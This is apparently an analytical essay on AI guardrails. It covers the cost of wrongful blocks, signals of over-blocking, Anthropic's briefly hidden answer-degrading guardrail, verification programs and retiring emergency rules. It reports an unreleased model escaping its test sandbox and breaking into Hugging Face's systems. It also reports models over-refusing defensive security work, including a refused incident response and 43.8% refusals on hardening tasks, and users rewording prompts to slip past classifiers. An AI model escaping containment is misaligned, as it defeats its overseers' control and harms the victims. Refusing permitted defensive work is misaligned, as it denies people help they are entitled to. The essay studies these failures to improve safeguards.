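Wrongly blocking 20 requests for each attempt stopped is reasonable if even one successful attempt in 500,000 would lead to a disaster as bad as 10 million wrongful blocks. A person whose question is wrongly blocked can often get an answer elsewhere, but nobody can undo the release of a biological weapon.

Developers may also have to choose safeguards before they know how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" level of cybersecurity capability, but applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule this out. That is a sensible way to treat a possible catastrophe at first, but it leaves open when to relax the safeguards. Developers can almost never rule out danger completely, so as evidence comes in, they need to reassess whether the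 blocks are justified.

The harm is much greater if most of the mistakes affect defenders. If all 20,000 extra blocks fell on the invented service's 50,000 daily security conversations, the guardrail would stop 40% of that work. Vaughan (2026) cites a benchmark of 2,390 tasks in which models refused defensive requests 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack. Benchmark tasks are not a sample of real traffic, so defenders may have less trouble in practice. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, which admits that the company's safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work".

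*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) uses its title phrase for this drawback. Bianco, who works for Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, gives an example from July 2026. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without its usual guardrails when the model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its main cloud-based model to help investigate, but the model refused. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, but the change delayed its response.

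Bianco's account is second-hand and does not specify how long the delay lasted, or whether a separate classifier blocked the request or the model itself refused. But the problem is real, because investigators need to examine the attacker's code and commands, and a filter given only this material may be unable to tell an investigator from the attacker. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting models is its business. Bianco doubts that most organizations could do the same during an attack.

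Attackers have more time to choose their tools. Bianco argues that they often don't need a jailbreak, because they can use GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which have far fewer restrictions, or remove the safety training from a model they have downloaded. If 90% of the attackers blocked by the invented service get the same help elsewhere, its guardrail blocks 990 attempts but prevents only 99 of them. It then makes about 200 wrongful blocks for each attempt it prevents.

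That figure depends on what the other models can do. Bianco believes they have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Stopping a jailbreak that gives unique help with a biological weapon is probably well worth even 200 wrongful blocks per attempt, but 20 is too many for a cybersecurity jailbreak that only reproduces what attackers can already download, particularly if the blocks mostly harm defenders. Giving verified defenders access without the block can reduce that harm, but only for those who completed verification before an emergency.

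Developers can't tell from their own traffic how many attackers have moved to other models. If daily attempts fall from 1,000 to 100, some attackers may have given up, which would mean the guardrail worked, but they may equally have switched to another service. Engineers would need outside evidence, such as tests of whether other models provide the same help or reports on the tools attackers use.

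### Signals to watch

No single measurement reliably reveals over-blocking, so engineers have to compare several.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate by topic, customer and language | A badly affected group that the average hides | Groups that nobody thought to track, and whether the blocks are mistakes |
| Appeals | What users were trying to do | People who don't notice the block or don't bother to appeal |
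| Rephrased retries | People who still want an answer after a block | People who leave, or who have learned to avoid certain words |
| Abandoned sessions | People who give up after a block | People who stay and accept a worse answer |
| Human review of sampled blocks | How many blocks are mistakes | Small groups, and purposes that the conversation doesn't reveal |

Engineers should track the number of conversations in each group as well as the block rate. If half the people who do security work leave the hypothetical service, the block rate for security stays at 20%, but the number of security conversations falls by about half. Large customers need separate attention because thousands of people may use the service through one company's account. Languages with few conversations are harder to monitor, since 50 conversations a day produce too few blocks for a reliable daily rate. Engineers can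 combine several weeks of data, but they will then notice faults later.

Appeals are best at revealing faults that affect many people. If one in 200 wrongly blocked users appeals, the invented service normally gets about 50 appeals a day. A rise to 30,000 wrongful blocks a day would produce about 150 appeals, which engineers should notice. But blocking an entire subject with 2,000 conversations a day would add only ten. A fault can also obstruct the appeal process. Vaughan lists a complaint about false flags that also blocked the verification process meant to resolve them.

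Retries are easy to count but hard to interpret. If the guardrail blocks a request and then allows a reworded version, it may have been wrong to block the first (a false positive) or wrong to allow the second (a false negative). Attackers reword their requests too, so someone has to read a sample of the blocked requests alongside their reworded versions. Vaughan advises programmers to choose less suspicious words when the classifier interrupts harmless work. Once people choose their words this way from the start, the logs show no blocks or retries, even though the guardrail is still making their work harder.

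Many sessions end because the user got what they wanted, so engineers need to compare blocks with ordinary answers on the same topic. If 30% of sessions end after an ordinary answer and 45% end after a block, the block probably accounts for only the extra 15 percentage points. Engineers can also check whether users who left after a block return the next week, because someone may close one session in annoyance and still come back.

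Reviewers can judge many blocks directly by reading a sample, but the share that are mistakes can be misleading. Suppose only blocks of the new jailbreak count as correct. Before the invented service changes its classifier, all 10,000 of its daily blocks are mistakes. Afterward, a random sample of 500 blocks would contain about 16 correct ones. The share of mistakes has fallen from 100% to 97%, but the number of people wrongly blocked has tripled. Engineers therefore have to multiply the share by the total number of blocks to see whether mistakes have increased.

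A random sample of that size would probably include only one block from a language whose speakers suffer 60 wrongful blocks a day. Reviewers should take extra samples from small groups and from topics close to the jailbreak. They will still misjudge some cases, because an incident responder and an attacker may paste in the same malicious code. Customers know why they sent a request, so their records can be better evidence than a reviewer's judgment. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse, and a developer could ask large customers to share those figures.

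User overrides can also signal that harmless work is being blocked. In Codex, a user can sometimes approve an action that the reviewer has denied, and OpenAI monitors these overrides along with the commands the reviewer flags most often. An override doesn't prove that the denial was a mistake, since people approve dangerous commands too. But if many users override the same denial soon after an update, engineers have a specific action to investigate and a good reason to compare the new policy with the old one.

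## Telling users, giving them control and narrowing the block

People can report a wrongful block only if they know it happened. Most guardrails produce a refusal or a notice, but in June 2026 Anthropic released one that produced neither.

### A guardrail that users could not see

When Fable 5's guardrails detected a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, users saw a notice and got their answer from a weaker model. Another guardrail made Fable 5's answers worse, without notice, when users asked about building frontier language models, such as designing training infrastructure or AI chips. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the methods included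 altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal calculations. Anthropic expected the guardrail to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build models as dangerous as its own but with weaker guardrails. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained why it had kept its guardrail secret. People can probe a visible guardrail, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden guardrail more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

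When users can see every block, they can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so the developer needs a safety margin to cover the rewordings. A guardrail that quietly gives mediocre answers can be harder to evade, because users may not realize it is there. But Anthropic had announced the guardrail in a public document, and the rival laboratories it was most worried about could easily compare Fable 5's answers with another model's.

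Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, told followers he found it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in his newsletter Interconnects, calls the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and treats the hidden one as the damaging part. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

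Hiding a guardrail also removes most of the signs of over-blocking. At the hypothetical service, 0.03% of traffic is 3,000 conversations a day. If one in ten of those is harmless, 300 people a day get a deliberately weakened answer and don't know there is anything to appeal. Everyone else who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the guardrail caused it. Kaspersky's silent signatures were also hidden, but they took no action on the user's files.

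Anthropic apologized the day after the release and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now visibly go to an Opus model. This meets Lambert's objection but not Howard's, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The increase may have been small, since *Refusals and fallback*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists this guardrail among those with low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. However, few people ask about the subject in the first place.

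### What a block message should contain

After a block in the Claude apps, a label on the answer identifies the model that wrote it. Software that uses the API receives a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic may reword the explanation at any time, so programs should rely on the category. When a block fits no named category, both fields are empty.

Users may still have trouble working out what triggered a block, because the classifiers check everything the model reads. Anthropic warns that memory, web search results or an attached file can trigger one. A programmer might reword a question five times when the cause is a file from last week. The table suggests what a block message should include.

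| Information | Value to a harmless user | Value to an attacker | Include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a block happened, and which model answered | High | Low, since attackers can often tell anyway | Yes |
| The broad subject | Shows whether to reword, appeal or apply for access | Low | Yes |
| Whether the cause was the message, a file or a search result | Saves pointless rewording | Some | Usually, but not for the most dangerous subjects |
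| The exact words that triggered the block | Makes rewording easy | High | No |
| The classifier's score | Very low | High | No |
| A reference number and a way to appeal | Lets staff find the conversation | Very low | Yes |
| That the restriction is temporary | Explains why a familiar request stopped working | Confirms that the developer is fixing something | Yes, once everyone has the change |

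Revealing the score is especially risky because it gives attackers information even when their attempts fail. If a guardrail blocks ten wordings of a prompt, the attacker learns only that none of them worked. Scores would also show which wording came closest to getting through.

Developers who build on a model need the machine-readable reason to monitor their own products. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises them to track refusals separately from errors. But a count of refusals can understate a block's effect. If a developer has set up automatic fallback, Anthropic may send the rest of a conversation to the weaker model for about an hour after a block. Those answers carry no new block marker, though the usage record shows which model ran. A coding agent that makes 60 requests in that hour could get 60 answers from the weaker model with only one block recorded.

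### Who may delay a change

Since the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike has let customers schedule its detection content. In March 2026 it updated the detection model in AIDR, its newer product that detects malicious prompts. Lapine writes in the release note that the improvements "apply automatically".

The update was meant to flag fewer harmless prompts, including those containing ordinary words such as "ignore", and to catch more disguised attacks. If it worked, customers who delayed it would have had more false alarms and missed more attacks in the meantime. But an update that improves average performance can still make it worse for a particular customer, which is usually why customers want to test updates first.

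A company that postpones an update to AIDR mainly endangers its own systems, so it can reasonably make that choice, but postponing a guardrail against weapons or cyberattacks endangers other people. Suppose a customer with 2% of the invented service's traffic runs a public chatbot and delays a jailbreak fix for a day. If attackers spread 1,000 attempts evenly across the service, about 20 succeed. If they discover that this chatbot still has the old guardrail, they can make all 1,000 attempts there, so the fix protects almost nobody.

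The developer could therefore allow short delays for guardrails against minor harms, and for customers whose systems outsiders can't reach, such as a tool for a company's own accountants. It should allow no delay for a guardrail against a severe jailbreak. For routine changes, it can offer customers a preview instead, running the new guardrail in shadow mode on their traffic and showing them which verdicts would change. Customers can then report serious problems before the release, and those who never look at the preview don't delay protection for the public.

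Customers can also control what happens after a block without putting anyone else at risk. Anthropic lets developers accept its recommended fallback or name up to three permitted models in order of preference, so a company can choose a model it has tested with its software. App users can turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation and they can edit the message.

### Access for verified professionals

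Penetration testers and vaccine researchers may need the answers that a guardrail blocks. A developer can check who they are and give them a less restrictive version. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered three levels of access since October 2026.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
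| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations, with up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, with up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individual applicants must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary. Applicants must also secure their accounts and, in most cases, let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

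*Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026) objects to these terms, pointing out that criminals don't need to ask for approval. The engineer who wrote it was using Claude Code, which found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that needed only a one-line fix. A guardrail then stopped the work. The engineer refused to wait days for approval or hand over an ID, and used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to confirm and fix the flaw.

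This is one person's account, and it overstates the data requirement, since organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. But the main complaint is fair. Anthropic says programmers don't need verification to patch known issues but may need it to prove that a flaw is exploitable. Someone fixing a flaw often has to do both, and can't tell beforehand which step the guardrail will block.

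Even two days is too long during an attack, and approval may not be the last step. In larger organizations, an administrator has to assign access to particular staff. A security firm needs separate approval to work for clients, which takes about a week for a managed service. On the developer console, a company that exceeds its user limit at the Red Team or Specialized level loses access in every workspace until it removes someone. A manager who adds staff during an incident could lock out the whole team.

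An emergency guardrail change can create a backlog of access requests. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer receives 100 applications a day and can review 120. A new block on security work then brings in 2,000 more at once. The next person to apply waits about 17 working days, and the backlog takes 100 working days to clear. Before releasing such a change, the developer could give temporary access to established customers with a clean record and verify them fully afterward.

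Some legitimate users will never qualify. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons an organization may not get access, including the legal environment where it operates and the risk that someone could force it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they mean verification can't replace a more precise guardrail.

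Biologists waited longer than security staff for this kind of access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* shows that in August 2026, two months after Fable 5's release, most professional biologists were still limited to Opus models. Anthropic was setting up an access program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with guardrails that permit more biology.

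### Narrowing the biology block

Most people with a biology question aren't professionals and have no reason to apply for special access, so they needed a better classifier. To make one, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

The update lets Fable 5 answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design because Anthropic considers those subjects dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. Virologists with innocent questions therefore gained little.

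Anthropic reports that the update reduced "biology-related fallbacks by about 85%" in its own tests across its products. Fallbacks are requests that went to a weaker model, whether or not the block was a mistake. False positives probably fell a lot, since the old classifier blocked nearly everything in biology, but the figure doesn't measure them directly.

An example with invented figures shows why the difference matters. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 biology blocks a day, 9,900 of them mistaken and 100 correct. Two different updates could each reduce the total number of blocks by 85%.

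| | Wrongful blocks | Correct blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| After a precise update | 1,400 | 100 | 1,500 |
| After a careless update | 1,485 | 15 | 1,500 |

The careless update lets through 85 harmful requests a day that the old classifier stopped, but total blocks and wrongful blocks look almost the same as after the precise update. Engineers have to test the classifier on harmful requests to tell the two updates apart. Anthropic checked this and said the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate.

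### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.2

The next large reduction came with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, there were about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, released in September. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

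These percentages also give a rough idea of what Fable 5.1 had been blocking. If nearly all its blocks were in those two subjects, and *x* is the share in cybersecurity, then

0.60*x* + 0.40(1 − *x*) = 0.55

so *x* is 0.75. About three-quarters of the blocks would have concerned cybersecurity, though rounding in the published figures could shift this considerably.

As in August, the figure counts all blocks, including correct ones. Anthropic says the guardrails are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, but Pogorelec gives no miss rate to support this. The comparison would also be misleading if the two versions had different users. Anthropic expanded verified access in October, so some security professionals may have moved from Fable to Mythos, which would reduce Fable's blocks even if the classifier had not improved. Testing both versions on the same conversations would avoid this problem.

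The reductions in biology blocks, 85% in August and 40% in November, can be combined only if Fable 5.1, the baseline for the second figure, blocked biology at the same rate as Fable 5 did after the August update. In that case, 0.15 × 0.60, or 9%, of the original number would remain. Neither figure can be combined with the one in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, which says the guardrails triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, and that figure covers every subject.

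Anthropic had emphasized the other kind of error, missed attacks, when Fable 5 returned in July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, highlights the block rate of over 99% for the reported jailbreak, which is little evidence of how well the guardrails block other techniques. Developers tend to publish the number they have just worked to improve. Readers need both the share of a fixed set of harmless requests that each version blocks and the share of a fixed set of attacks that it misses.

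### Closing the emergency

Emergency rules are easy to forget once the jailbreak stops working, and the harmless conversations they block add up. A pattern rule that matches 0.001% of harmless conversations blocks about 100 a day at the invented service, too few to set off an alarm. If engineers add 40 such rules in a year without removing any, and each rule matches different conversations, together they block 4,000 a day, a 40% increase on the normal 10,000.

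Every emergency rule should go live with an expiry date, perhaps two weeks away for a broad block and three months for a narrow pattern. The date should prompt a decision to renew or remove the rule, not switch it off automatically. If nobody decides in time, the decision should go to a more senior person.

A team should own the rule and make that decision, because a single engineer may change jobs. An owner and a date might also have prevented McAfee's failure to restore its altered test environment.

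At the review, the owner should check how many attacks and harmless conversations the rule has matched recently, and whether the permanent classifier now stops the saved attacks without it. A rule with no recent matches may still be needed, because attackers may have stopped only while it was in place and could return once it is gone. Removing the rule is also a guardrail change, so engineers should roll out the removal in rings and keep replaying the saved attacks.

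Once the fix has reached everyone, the developer should publish an account of when the problem started and ended, which users it affected, why the tests missed it, and what has changed since. The account should include figures for wrongful blocks and missed attacks, but leave out any prompt that might still work on another model. CrowdStrike published its full technical analysis 18 days after the crash, in enough detail for other companies to look for the same mistakes in their own software.

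The account should also preserve the developer's earlier statements. When Anthropic made its hidden guardrail visible, it added a dated note of the change to its *System Card* (2026) but replaced the old description with a new one. Readers can still find the original wording, that the guardrail would "not be visible to the user", because outsiders such as Willison (2026) had quoted it.

Finally, engineers should turn every failure into a permanent test that runs before each later release. The test should include the saved attack and its variants for a jailbreak, or the harmless request, such as the one-line security fix, and several similar ones for a wrongful block. Failures outside the classifier need tests too. After a rollback that restored the wrong threshold, engineers can add a check that the model and threshold match. For a hidden guardrail, the test should trigger a block in every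 app and through the programming interface, and confirm that each block produces a notice and a reason.
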